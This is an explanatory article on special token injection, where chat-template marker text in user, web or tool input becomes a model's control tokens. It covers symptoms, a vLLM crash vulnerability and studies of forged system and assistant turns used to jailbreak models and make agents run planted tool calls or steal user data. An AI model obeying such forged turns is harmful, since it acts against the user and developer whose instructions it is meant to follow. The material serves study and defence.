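# Special token injection: when user text is read as a language model's control tokens

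## How text becomes tokens, and how user text can produce a control token

Special token injection is a fault in the software that passes text to a language model. The model reads text as whole numbers, and a few of these numbers are control tokens that mark the layout of the input. One marks the end of a document, and others mark where each turn of a conversation starts and ends. The fault occurs when text from a user, a web page or a tool contains characters that spell a control token, and the software converts them into the token itself. The model may then stop early, answer a question nobody asked, or follow an instruction that seems to come from the developer.

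### Tokens, control tokens and chat templates

A token is the unit of text a language model processes, such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. Each token has an integer id, and the model receives only these ids. A program called the tokenizer converts characters into ids and ids back into characters. It is separate from the model and has its own training stage.

OpenAI's GPT models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a token with its own id. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) builds up the method in code. For GPT-2, released in 2019, OpenAI ran 50,000 merges, which brought the total to 50,256 ids. The vocabulary has 50,257 entries because OpenAI separately registered the end-of-text token, id 50256.

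A control token is a token that developers reserve for marking structure, and its number is a reserved id. Libraries and papers mostly call it a "special token". During training, developers join unrelated documents into one long stream and put the end-of-text token, id 50256, between them. The token has no built-in meaning, so the model has to learn from examples that the text before it has no bearing on what follows.

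After this training, a model only continues text. In an example from *Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 8B treats "Hello!" as the opening of a passage to complete. To make a model converse, developers train it further on conversations in which control tokens mark the start and end of every turn, with a role name such as "system", "user", "assistant" or "tool" near the opening marker. The system turn contains the developer's standing instructions, and developers train models to rank it above the user's turn. A fixed pattern called the chat template arranges the markers, role names and messages into one prompt.

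Even after this, the model still only continues a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide points out, and the markers in that sequence are its evidence of who is speaking. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) says the model should find the most recent control token and read the role name right after it. A two-layer network could do this. But the rule is safe only if nothing except the chat template can put a marker's reserved id into the sequence.

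### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer's standing instruction is "Answer briefly." and a user asks for the capital of France. The application stores the request as a list of two messages, each with a role field and a content field. At this stage it is clear who wrote what, because everything in the user message's content field came from the user.

The chat template then writes the list out as one string. In ChatML, the format OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT in 2023, the string begins with an opening marker, the word "system", a line break, the developer's instruction and a closing marker. The user's message follows in the same format. The string ends with another opening marker and the word "assistant", and the model's reply starts after that.

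Next the tokenizer scans the string. The fast tokenizers examined in *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) check the string against a table of added tokens before running byte-pair encoding. They replace each marker they find with its reserved id and run byte-pair encoding only on the remaining text.

A user who knows the format can add a false system turn. After the question about France, the user types the characters that spell the closing marker, a line break, the characters that spell the opening marker, the word "system", another line break, and "Answer in French." The user doesn't need to close this turn, because the template adds a closing marker anyway. The tokenizer converts the typed markers into control tokens along with the genuine ones, so the model receives a system turn, a user turn and a second system turn, and will probably answer in French. This instruction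 is harmless, but the user could put any other instruction in its place.

Once the template has joined the messages into one string, no later step can recover who wrote which part. Suppose a genuine request has three messages because the developer added a second system message reading "Answer in French." The template turns it into exactly the same string as the forged request with two messages, so no program can tell from the string alone which request produced it. The scan for markers then turns the user's characters into control tokens.

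OpenAI acknowledged this problem when it published ChatML. Its document showed conversations as lists in which each control token is an object separate from the text. It also showed the same conversations as single strings, labeled "unsafe raw string", and warned that this format "inherently allows injections from user input containing special-token syntax".

An application that sends a list of separate messages may still be vulnerable, because the server often joins them into one text. The attacker also does not have to be the user. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, passes marker text in a tool's result to the model as the reserved id. A web page that an assistant fetches can therefore contain a false system turn.

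### The same characters, two encodings

A tokenizer can encode marker text in two ways, depending on how the software calls it. The comments in *tiktoken / core.py*, a source file of OpenAI's tokenizer library, give both encodings of the end-of-text string under the GPT-2 vocabulary. If the caller allows control tokens, the string becomes the single id 50256. If the caller asks for ordinary text, it becomes seven ordinary tokens: an angle bracket, a vertical bar, "end", "of", "text", a second bar and a closing bracket. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, ran the same comparison on Microsoft's small model Phi-3 in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (2024). The marker for the assistant's turn became either the single id 32001 or six ordinary tokens. Yeung gives the corresponding numbers for the opening of a system turn in GPT-4o.

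| Marker text | Tokenizer | With control tokens | As ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of text | GPT-2 | 50256 | 27, 91, 437, 1659, 5239, 91, 29 |
| Start of the assistant's turn | Phi-3 | 32001 | 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989, 29958 |
| Opening of a system turn, with role name | GPT-4o | 200264, 17360, 200266 | 27, 91, 321, 10949, 91, 29, 17360, 27, 91, 321, 145582, 91, 29 |

Both GPT-4o encodings contain the id 17360, which stands for the word "system" and is an ordinary token. They differ only in the tokens for the markers around it.

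The fault is hard to see because both encodings decode to the same characters, so only the token ids show which one the model received. Zhan and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen3 encodes the twelve-character opening marker as either one reserved id or six ordinary tokens, and that the request, the text the server handles and the audit log look identical in both cases.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did much to make developers aware of this. His two-hour lecture on tokenizers appeared on 20 February 2024, and Willison (2024) recommended it the same day in *Let's build the GPT Tokenizer*. In the lecture, Karpathy typed the end-of-text string into a web tool that displays tokens as one types. The tool showed a run of ordinary tokens until he typed the last character, when it replaced them all with the single token 50256.

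Karpathy then asked GPT-4 to print the string. The reply was a question about which string he meant, and rewording the request did not help. Karpathy did not know what OpenAI's servers were doing with the characters, but suspected that some call to the tokenizer allowed end-of-text in user input. The demonstration shows that something happened to the string between the user and the reply. It does not show whether the server parsed the string, which would put a control token in the model's input, or silently deleted it, which would not.

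Karpathy's August 2024 post, *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, shows the token ids directly. In its example, the Hugging Face tokenizer for Llama 3, at its default settings, encodes a string that contains the end-of-text marker. The output starts with 128000, a begin-of-text token that the tokenizer adds automatically, which may surprise a developer. The output later includes 128001, the end-of-text token, which the tokenizer parsed from characters that a user could have written.

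Karpathy wanted libraries to stop parsing control tokens out of strings altogether, and guessed, without counting, that about half of existing code had a related bug. Yang and colleagues have since measured something close to this. They took the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub and kept the 256 whose tokenizers loaded and had a chat template and suitable control tokens. All 256 tokenizers turned marker text in a message into a reserved id by default, and 99.6% did so through the template function that serving software calls. These figures describe tokenizers, whereas Karpathy's guess concerned applications, some of which take precautions. But an application built on one of these models has the fault unless its developer takes precautions.

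### Where the comparison with SQL injection holds

SQL injection is an attack on programs that build a database command by pasting a user's text into it. If the user types a quotation mark and then a command, such as one to delete a table, the quotation mark closes the text field early and the database executes the rest. The standard protection is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's text to the database separately so the text cannot become part of the command.

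Karpathy called special token injection equivalent to SQL injection, and OpenAI had drawn the same parallel in the ChatML document the year before. The parallel is exact about the cause, since in both cases a program joins trusted structure and untrusted text into one string, and a parser later reads some of the untrusted text as structure. The remedy also has the same form. If one piece of code writes the control tokens and another, which cannot produce any reserved ID, encodes the messages, no message can contain a control token. Yang and colleagues describe special token injection as the one part of prompt injection that "admits a guarantee rather than a mitigation".

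The parallel with databases is imperfect. A database follows a strict grammar, so a quotation mark passed as data cannot act as syntax. A language model has no such grammar, and it may respond to the seven ordinary tokens that spell end-of-text because they resemble the control token. Edelman and colleagues found that marker text in a tool's output often leads a model to treat the words after it as a genuine user message, even though the tokenizer has encoded every character as ordinary text. The effect is stronger when those words also sound like a user's request.

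Their explanation starts with the training data. In normal conversations, several rules for identifying the speaker all give the right answer. The strict rule uses only control tokens. A looser one looks for a role name at what seems to be the start of a message, and another uses style, since short instructions usually come from users and blocks of structured data from tools. Training on ordinary conversations does little to favor the strict rule, and the models they tested relied on mixtures of the looser ones. Yeung adds that forged turns also work because the role name has the same token id as in a real turn, and the GPT-4o numbers support this.

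How far to trust the comparison with SQL injection depends on what one hopes to fix with it. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) proposed an interface that would take instructions and data as separate parameters, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with the models available then. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, went further in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argued that the comparison is dangerous because a model doesn't distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. That is a good objection to expecting separate encoding to stop a model from following untrusted text. It doesn't affect the narrower claim about ids, because whether 128001 appears in the input depends on the tokenizer call, and a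 developer can control that completely.

### Prompt injection and glitch tokens

Prompt injection is the general term for untrusted text that a model follows as if it were an instruction, and most of it involves no control tokens. Willison coined the term for an example by Riley Goodside, in which a developer asks GPT-3 to translate a text into French, but the text contains an instruction to ignore the directions above and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt. Even a perfect tokenizer setup would not have prevented this, because the text contained only ordinary tokens.

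A forged marker is one of many prompt injection techniques. *SoK* (2026), a catalogue of these techniques, classifies it as "structural spoofing", along with plain-text labels that name the system and tags that present a passage as system data. The parsing fault can also occur outside prompt injection, with no attacker or instruction involved, such as when someone pastes in a tutorial on tokenizers.

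Glitch tokens also cause odd behaviour, but for a different reason. The best-known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user who posted constantly on a forum devoted to counting. The name apparently appeared so often in the text OpenAI used to build the tokenizer that it got its own token, but very rarely in the text used to train the model. When users asked GPT-3 models to repeat the name, they got evasions, unrelated words and sometimes insults. Karpathy's lecture compares such a token to unallocated memory in a computer program. A control token, by contrast, appears at every document break or turn boundary in the training data, so the model responds to it strongly. Checking the token ids helps distinguish the two problems. If a strange reply follows a string that became a reserved id, the likely cause is that the tokenizer parsed the string as a control marker. A single ordinary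 id for an unlikely string suggests a glitch token, which encoding the string as ordinary text will not fix.

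## Recognising the failure: blank replies, unrelated answers, errors and crashes

Token ids show whether a tokenizer has read marker text as control tokens, but developers usually check them only after something visibly goes wrong. Text may disappear, a reply may break off, the model may answer a question nobody asked, a tool may reject a harmless file, or the server may crash. All of these symptoms can also have causes that don't involve control tokens.

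### Missing text and replies that break off

In 2023 a ChatGPT user sent a message containing only the end-of-text string, and ChatGPT replied that the prompt was empty. When the user refreshed the page, the string had disappeared from the displayed conversation too. It also vanished from a longer message in which the user asked ChatGPT to correct a sentence containing it.

The user guessed that OpenAI's servers were deleting the string, perhaps because it was a glitch token that OpenAI had switched off. Deletion fits the evidence, because a tokenizer produces ids and doesn't change the saved message, so some other program probably removed the string. But the string need not have been a glitch token, since OpenAI had a good reason to keep a working control token out of users' messages. Reddit users had reported strange answers to the same string about two months earlier, when it did not yet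 vanish, so OpenAI may have added the deletion in between. If so, the blank reply was a side effect of a protection, and the model never received the control token.

An undated post on OpenAI's forum, *ChatGPT struggles to express the end of text token* (thread last active on 6 February 2024), shows a reply that stopped early. ChatGPT was explaining the special tokens in GPT models. It printed a start-of-text string in full, but the reply ended just after the next opening quotation mark, where the end-of-text string should have come. The poster's explanation was that ChatGPT had not escaped the string, meaning written it in a form that software would treat as plain text.

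GPT-2's vocabulary has an end-of-text token but no start-of-text token. If the same was true of ChatGPT's vocabulary, the model had to spell the start-of-text string in ordinary tokens but could produce the end-of-text string as a single control token, which would have told the server that the reply was over. Alternatively, the server may have been scanning the reply for certain strings and stopping when it found one, which would look the same on screen.

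Most unfinished replies have a more ordinary cause. In another thread on the forum, *ChatGPT sometimes not finish its code or sentence*, one participant attributed the cut-offs to the limit on a reply's length. Blank replies may also have other causes. The developer who posted *Gemini 2.5 Pro with empty response.text* sometimes got no text after a web search, although the API gave "STOP" as the finish reason and the developer mentioned no marker. A finish reason can therefore indicate that a reply reached the length limit, but "STOP" does not show that marker text was involved.

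A better check is to repeat the request with a harmless word in place of the marker text. If only the original fails, the prompt's token count, which many APIs report, may show what the server did with the string. The string adds nothing to the count if the server deletes it, one token if the server reads it as a control token, and several if the server encodes it as ordinary text. The count can mislead if the server counts the tokens before deleting the string. Developers who run their own model can print the raw token ids of the prompt and the reply. The raw ids are more reliable than the decoded text because software often drops control tokens when it converts a reply to text.

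### Answers to questions nobody asked

In July 2023 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini was using GPT-4 to write code when he asked it about the GPT-2 tokenizer and got text about obesity. In *Little Bobby* (2023), he traced the change of subject to the end-of-text token. GPT-4 ignored the token's string when he typed it, so he had the model produce it by removing the spaces from a spaced-out version. After writing the string, the model behaved as if one document had ended and another had begun.

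This asymmetry makes sense because typed text and generated text reach the model by different routes. OpenAI's software can delete a string from a user's message before the model receives it. But the model generates its output one token at a time, and the server adds each new id directly to the sequence from which the model predicts the next. A reserved id in the output therefore becomes part of the model's input without passing through the tokenizer or a filter on user text.

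Carlini guessed that the reply continued after the token because the base model had learned to end documents with the end-of-text token, while later chat training used a different token to end a conversation. The server's code might have stopped only at the second token, in which case the model would have kept writing after end-of-text, without any context for the new document. If so, the broken-off reply on OpenAI's forum and the text about obesity could have the same origin, and the outcome would depend on whether the server stopped at end-of-text.

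Carlini also described how someone might use the bug against a chatbot that automatically inserts user data into its prompt. He compared it loosely to null-string injection, in which a zero byte makes a program treat text as ending too early. He reported the bug to OpenAI on 18 July and published his post on 3 August. OpenAI told him it was not worried about anyone exploiting the bug, and Carlini himself called it "not really an exploit". The string can disrupt a reply, but by itself it doesn't let an attacker choose what the model writes next.

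The stray text is fluent because a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, however little text precedes it. The server draws one token, then another that fits it, and after a few more the text has a subject for the model to continue. Kwon and Zou (2026) tested this on 16 open models in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*. They left out the chat template and gave each model short openings with no topic, such as "Actually," or a punctuation mark. The 256,000 outputs covered subjects from law to cooking and archaeology, and most were coherent. The most common subjects varied by model family. Programming and mathematics made up more than half of the output from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open models, while Meta's Llama models most often wrote literature.

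Chat models can also invent the user's side of a conversation. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 chat models only the markers that open a user's turn, and the models wrote plausible questions. When the researchers added the markers for the assistant's turn, the models answered their own questions. This produced 4 million questions with answers. More than half of the larger model's questions were requests for information, and others were requests for advice, plans or creative writing. Someone who saw such an exchange in an application could easily mistake it for another user's chat.

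In 2023, a programmer received unrelated answers from OpenAI's API even though the user's text contained no control token. AI Incident Database's *I Think I Found a Privacy Exploit in ChatGPT* (2023) reproduces the programmer's account. A bug in the programmer's code was sending empty prompts, and the API returned answers about tattoo laws in South Korea, attraction to fictional characters and the most-used emojis. The programmer came to believe that many of the answers were meant for other users, but admitted that the model might have made them up. OpenAI's bug bounty programme replied that the model had started from a random token and built on it. "Random" here means drawn according to the model's learned probabilities, which is why the results resembled real answers.

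The suspicion was reasonable at the time, because a bug had just shown some users the titles of other people's conversations (Tech Newsday, *ChatGPT experiences privacy glitch*, March 2023). In January 2024 another user found unfamiliar conversations containing passwords, but OpenAI told Android Authority (2024) that someone had taken over the account and used it. In both cases the unfamiliar material appeared in the account's chat history, whereas text that a model invents from an empty prompt appears as the reply to a request.

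Developers have continued to make the same mistake with newer models. In *What happens when you send a blank context window?*, a developer sent GPT-4.1 a single title line with no user message, received a long, well-organised answer, and wondered whether it belonged to someone else's API call. *Requests in Batch processing have access to other batch requests causing hallucinations* describes a batch of Gemini requests in which some data fields were left empty and the model returned convincing data for the right country. The developer concluded that the data came from other requests in the batch, but the requests with empty fields still contained an instruction and a schema for the answer, which the model could have used to generate the data.

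Factual errors in a stray answer can suggest that the model invented it rather than returning another user's answer. In May 2025 a researcher told OpenAI that its transcription service was returning other users' answers, including a financial report on a Kazakh company. OpenAI found that recordings above a certain token limit reached the model as an empty input. The researcher withdrew the claim after noticing that the report's figures were suspiciously round and did not match public filings. Even accurate details would not have proved a leak, because models can reproduce their training data. Kwon and Zou found working links to personal social media accounts in repetitive text from Llama models.

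An unprompted reply can do more damage when the model can use tools. In *API calls with empty input*, a team building an agent on GPT-4 Turbo reported that, without a user message, the model invented tasks based on its standing instructions or earlier messages and called functions to carry them out.

To find the cause, a developer should look for the end-of-text id in the prompt and in the reply just before the subject changes. If the id is in neither place, the developer should check whether the user's message was empty when it reached the model. Sending a blank request will show whether the model produces similar text without an end-of-text id.

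Open models in 2026 still write freely from a vague opening when the template is missing. Kwon and Zou found that, with a standard template, models often responded to the same openings by asking what the user wanted. A long, unrelated essay from a recent chat model is therefore a reason to check that the template is in place.

### Errors on harmless files

Some software rejects marker text. On Sourcegraph's forum, a user of its coding assistant described a project for learning about language models, whose files contained chat markers. The assistant rejected the files with the message *Disallowed special token found*, which is also the thread's title. Someone replied that the check was a guardrail against prompt injection and was there "by design".

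Augment's coding agent, Auggie, failed in the same way. GitHub user quan-ngo-ts reported in *Disallowed special token found* that version 0.17.0 stopped when asked to view a source file containing the marker that closes a chat turn. The marker entered through the agent's file-reading tool rather than the user's message, so anyone who can add a file to a project could stop such an agent, by accident or on purpose.

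These errors mean that a safety check has worked but has also blocked a legitimate task. They can still occur in 2026. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, includes a tool that uses OpenAI's tokenizer library to split documents into pieces of a given length. The tool's reference page lists every special token as disallowed by default, so a tutorial on chat templates that contains one of these tokens could interrupt a job preparing documents for search.

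The error message often names the marker, so a developer can search the file for it. Removing the marker from a copy and trying again should confirm the cause. If the file contains no marker, the application may have added one itself. In a GitHub issue titled *Error*, users of the coding assistant Continue got the message "special tags are not allowed as part of the prompt". One of them could find no such tags, but Continue had generated them, and replacing one line with an empty array fixed the error. Inspecting the complete prompt as well as the user's text can reveal markers like these.

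### Server crashes

Marker text can also crash the software that runs a model. Some models that accept images mark each image's place in the text with a placeholder token, while the server keeps the images' dimensions in a separate list. The serving program vLLM counted the placeholders in the prompt and looked up the dimensions for each one. If a user typed out a placeholder without attaching an image, the tokenizer still produced the reserved id, and vLLM raised an unhandled error when it tried to read the first entry of an empty list.

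OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3409* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes the signs of this failure. The request fails with HTTP status 500, and the log contains "IndexError: list index out of range" from the function that computes input positions. In some deployments the worker, the process that runs the model, also exits, and capacity stays reduced until someone restarts it. A single text-only request can cause the failure, and text that spells a video placeholder has the same effect.

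The vulnerability, officially CVE-2026-44222, affects vLLM from version 0.6.1 until the fix in version 0.20.0, according to GitLab's advisory of the same name (5 May 2026). A server running an affected version with a suitable image or video model can still crash this way.

The advisory is inconsistent about the severity of the problem. It describes the attack as "unauthenticated" and its severity as high, but gives a score of 6.5 out of 10, which counts as medium. That score assumes the attacker has low-level privileges, such as an ordinary account. If the attacker needs no privileges, the same formula gives 7.5, which counts as high. The higher score fits servers that let strangers send text without logging in.

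Pengyu Ding and Ziteng Xu, who found this failure, had presented the attack at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025. Their slides with colleagues, *Token Injection*, show similar failures in two other serving programs. In Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, one request corrupted the server's state and a second crashed the GPU worker. In Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, a single request made the program read outside its permitted memory and crash. The talk's abstract, Black Hat's *Token Injection* (2025), also lists effects on cloud platforms run by Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

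According to the slides, those three companies had fixed the problem by the time of the talk, while the developers of Ollama and TensorRT-LLM had not responded. Meta classed its case as "Self-Dos", meaning that attackers could only disrupt their own session. The slides also list vLLM as fixed, but the 2026 advisory counts every release before 0.20.0 as affected. The advisory is the safer guide because it is newer and gives exact versions.

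Ding and colleagues also tested whether marker text could expose or alter other users' conversations. Their program sent many test inputs to the servers and found no such flaw. They couldn't see inside the servers, so the result doesn't rule out a leak, and they called for deeper research. But the result suggests that when a stranger's chat seems to appear in a reply, it is more likely invented than leaked.

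| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The string vanishes, or the model calls the message empty | The server deleted the marker text | Look at the saved message, and compare token counts with and without the string |
| The reply breaks off where a marker should appear | The model produced a control token, or the server stopped at the string | Read the reply's raw ids, and repeat the request with a harmless word |
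| The model answers a question nobody asked | An end-of-text token or an empty prompt left the model without a subject | Look for the reserved id before the change of subject, and send a blank request for comparison |
| An error mentions a special token or tag | A safety check rejected marker text | Search the file and the complete prompt, and retry without the marker |
| Status 500, or a worker that exits | The text spells an image or video placeholder with no matching data | Look for the IndexError in the log, and check whether vLLM is older than 0.20.0 |

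## How much power a forged marker has over a model

The failures described so far mostly spoil a reply or stop a server. A forged marker can also make a model do what an attacker wants. How often this happens varies widely between models, and many of the experiments that measured it cannot show whether the tokenizer fault was responsible.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to write something its developers trained it to refuse. A model that starts its reply by agreeing usually goes on to comply, so attackers often try to make it start with words such as "Sure, here is". With a forged marker, they can write those words themselves. The user's message contains the request, then the marker that ends the user's turn and starts the assistant's, then the opening of a compliant answer. If the marker works, the model continues the answer as if it had written the opening itself.

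Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Context*, tested this on Vicuna, Mixtral, Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They added the forged opening to four existing jailbreak methods. GCG appends an optimised string of characters to the request, AutoDAN evolves prompts through many small changes, PAIR has a second model rewrite the prompt after each failure, and DeepInception hides the request inside nested fictional scenes. They counted an attempt as a success if the reply contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. GPT-4 separately rated each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5.

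The paper reports a gain of approximately 40%, meaning percentage points. Averaged over the five models, the attack success rate rose by 55 points for GCG, 39 for PAIR, 37 for AutoDAN and 18 for DeepInception. Across the four attacks, the mean success rate more than doubled, from 33% to 71%, with a mean gain of 37 points.

However, the refusal list is a crude measure of success. With AutoDAN, the success rate doubled, but the average harm rating rose only from 3.41 to 3.43. The forged opening made DeepInception less successful on GPT-3.5 and Vicuna.

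The experiment is even weaker as evidence about control tokens. Vicuna's template separates the turns with the plain words "USER:" and "ASSISTANT:". The example prompt for Llama-2 contains the markers spelled out one letter at a time, with an instruction to join the letters, so the tokenizer could not have recognised the markers. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the researchers used markers from GPT-2 "without confirming compatibility".

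In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) sent 520 harmful requests to eight models. In their most successful attack, the attacker's text runs past the end of the user's turn and supplies the first words of the assistant's reply. Llama-3 8B complied with 1.1% of the requests when asked directly and with all of them when the attack used openings tailored to each request, as measured by a list of refusal phrases. Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies unsafe text, judged 0.0% of Llama-3 8B's replies harmful without the attack and 94.1% with it. Llama-2 was the most resistant model, but the classifier still judged 31% of its replies harmful.

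Jiang and colleagues also tried omitting all the template's markers. The classifier then flagged Llama-3's replies to half of the requests as harmful, which suggests that the model's refusal training depends partly on the usual layout. This attack requires control of the whole prompt, which users of chat applications do not normally have. Supplying the start of a reply requires access to the assistant's turn. Some APIs provide that access, and elsewhere an attacker could get it through the tokenizer fault. *ChatBug* therefore measures what an attacker gains after reaching the assistant's turn, but not how often a marker typed into a message would get them there.

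Models outside these two papers had the same weakness. *MetaBreak* (2025) reports higher success rates than either paper's method on four other open models, including Llama-3.3 70B.

Tests on hosted models are also hard to interpret because, as in Karpathy's test of GPT-4, an outsider cannot tell whether the server turned the marker text into a reserved id, encoded it as ordinary text or deleted it. A successful attack could come from the tokenizer fault, which a developer can fix, or from the model's response to the marker's spelling, which would remain after the fix. An attack may also fail because the marker never reached the model.

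### Agents that read tool output

A forged marker can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning it can call tools to read web pages, send messages or make payments. This is because an agent may carry out a planted instruction using the user's permissions.

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) compared two ways of writing such an instruction. The plain version began with an urgent line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. The template version used the same words, but put the urgent line in a forged system turn and the attacker's instruction in a forged user turn.

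In AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents complete simulated tasks in banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out every step of the planted task. The forged template raised the average attack success rate across six open-weight models from 5.18% to 32.05%. On InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark, the rate rose from 15.13% to 45.90%.

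The effect varied widely between models. On AgentDojo, forging the markers raised the attack's success rate from 0.3% to 51.4% for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b, but only from 6.1% to 19.3% for xAI's Grok-2. Chang and colleagues point out that Grok-2's template has little more than a light separator between turns, so a forged version may influence the model less. Against most models, the attack worked better when the planted text contained a whole forged conversation in which a user and an assistant had already agreed on the harmful action. With this version, the largest Qwen3 model carried out the planted task in 80.5% of cases.

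Chang and colleagues reached all their models, including the open ones, through hosted APIs, so they could not see the token ids. For example, Qwen3's template raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 6.4% to 27.3%. The two models' templates open a turn with the same characters, so OpenAI's server may have read those characters as a control token, or GPT-4o may have responded to their appearance.

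In the same paper, rewriting the markers in look-alike Unicode characters cut the attack's success on Qwen3 from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same rate as the plain attack. The rewriting stops the tokenizer from recognising the markers, but it also changes the text, so either could explain the fall. However, GPT-oss's template raised success on Qwen3 to 36.0%, about double the plain attack's rate, even though Qwen3 has no reserved ids for GPT-oss's turn markers. At least part of a template's power must therefore come from its visible form.

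### Changing the ids and keeping the characters

Zhan and colleagues separated the two explanations by running open models themselves and sending them token ids instead of text. They could then build prompts that decode to identical text but contain different ids, which is impossible through an API that accepts only strings.

The test cases come from InjecAgent, where an agent reads one tool response containing a planted instruction. In the 400 "direct harm" cases, the instruction is to call a harmful tool, and in another 400 it is to steal the user's data. The forged text closes the tool's turn, opens a system turn with the attacker's instruction, and then opens a user turn. The attack succeeds if the model's next output calls the attacker's tool.

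Zhan and colleagues compared three versions of each prompt:

- **Reserved:** the forged markers become reserved ids, as they do by default.
- **Split:** the same markers become several ordinary tokens each.
- **Matched:** the markers keep their reserved ids, but the researchers break ordinary words near the start of the tool response into smaller pieces until the prompt has as many tokens as the split version.

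The matched version is necessary because splitting the markers does two things at once. It removes the reserved ids, and it makes the prompt longer, by 31 to 33 tokens on Llama-3.1. Earlier research had shown that cutting the same text into unusual tokens can alter a model's behaviour. If the researchers had compared only the reserved and split versions, a sceptic could have blamed the extra tokens. The matched and split versions have the same characters and the same number of tokens, so the researchers measured the value of the reserved ids as

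gap = attack success rate (matched) − attack success rate (split).

On Llama-3.1-8B, the reserved version succeeded in 98.2% of the direct-harm cases. The matched version succeeded in 97.8%, so the extra tokens barely lowered the attack's success rate. The split version succeeded in only 39.7%, which is 58 points lower than the matched version, or roughly 230 of the 400 cases.

| Model | Reserved | Matched | Split | Plain role labels | Gap in points |
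|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 59 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8 |

In the column for plain role labels, the attacker writes words such as "System:" instead of markers. On Llama-3.1, these labels worked better than the split markers, so a forged template without its reserved ids worked less well than no template.

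The gap might also arise because splitting a marker disturbs the text at a sensitive point, while the matched version disturbs it further away. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with the extra tokens right next to the markers. The gap on Llama-3.1 stayed above 40 points, and on GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS it hardly changed. They also replaced the word "system" in the forged turn with "user". This changed the gap by less than three points on Llama-3.1 and Qwen3-8B, which suggests that the false turn boundary matters more for those models than the role named in the forged turn. On GLM-4.5 the gap shrank by 25 points, so the role name matters for some models.

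Qwen3-8B behaved differently from the other three models. Attacks with split markers still succeeded in 75.3% of cases, far more often than attacks with plain role labels, so most of the template's power on this model came from its visible text. Capitalising the first letter of each split marker lowered the success rate by 39 points on Qwen3-8B and by less than five on the other three.

Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When the researchers switched this off, the split version's success rate fell from 75% to 36%, while the versions with reserved ids became slightly more successful, so the gap grew from 8 points to 50. In many of the new failures, the model called no tool. Zhan and colleagues suggest that a reserved id directly signals a new turn, whereas without one the model has to infer this from the text, often by reasoning. A small gap measured with reasoning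 on may therefore not stay small with it off.

The gaps are smaller when an agent has to complete a whole task. Over 409 combinations of user task and planted task in AgentDojo, the gap was 10 points on Qwen3-8B and 7 on the larger Qwen3-32B. Attacks on complete tasks succeed less often to begin with, which leaves less room for a gap. The relative effect can still be large. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Llama-3.1 carried out the planted task in 19.1% of the matched cases and 6.7% of the split ones, a fall of about two thirds.

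### Where the effect comes from

A model first uses each token's id number to look up a vector, a long list of numbers that it learned during training. Zhan and colleagues tested whether this vector gives a marker its power over the model by replacing only the vectors at the markers' positions in a prompt and leaving the tokens unchanged.

On Llama-3.1, the attack succeeded in 98.2% of cases with the original vectors. Success fell to 58.4% when the researchers instead used the average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary tokens. It was 96.1% with the vector of a different control token, one that normally marks a call to a built-in tool. More surprisingly, it was 98.4% with the vector of the nearest ordinary token, the one whose vector is most like the marker's.

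A marker's power therefore comes from its vector, not its id. On Llama-3.1, some everyday tokens have vectors close enough to have the same effect, so removing the reserved ids may not stop an attacker who finds those tokens. Tests against a defended system confirmed this. The result was weaker on Qwen3-8B, where the attack depends less on the reserved ids. The two ordinary replacements gave 77% and 78%, about the same as splitting the markers, while another control token's vector gave 87%.

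The preference for reserved markers seems to come from the training that turns a base model into a chat model. Zhan and colleagues compared three models before and after this training. They could not count tool calls, because base models do not end their turns properly. Instead, they gave each model the start of a tool call and compared its logits for the attacker's tool and the user's tool. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

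None of the three base models clearly favoured the reserved markers, and two favoured the split ones. After chat training, all three favoured the reserved markers. The gap rose from 0.15 to 7.82 logits on Qwen3-1.7B, but only from −0.46 to 0.68 on Qwen3-8B. This may be because reserved markers appear in chat training only where a turn really starts or ends, so the model learns to rely on them, including forged ones with the same id.

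### The case for style and visible text

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who is speaking mainly from the text's style. They trained simple classifiers, called role probes, to estimate from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to each token. They used the same web passages inside different role tags for training, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags.

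The researchers then placed messages from real users inside a tool's tags. In four open models, the probes still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user. If the models had relied on the tags, the probes should have identified the messages as tool output.

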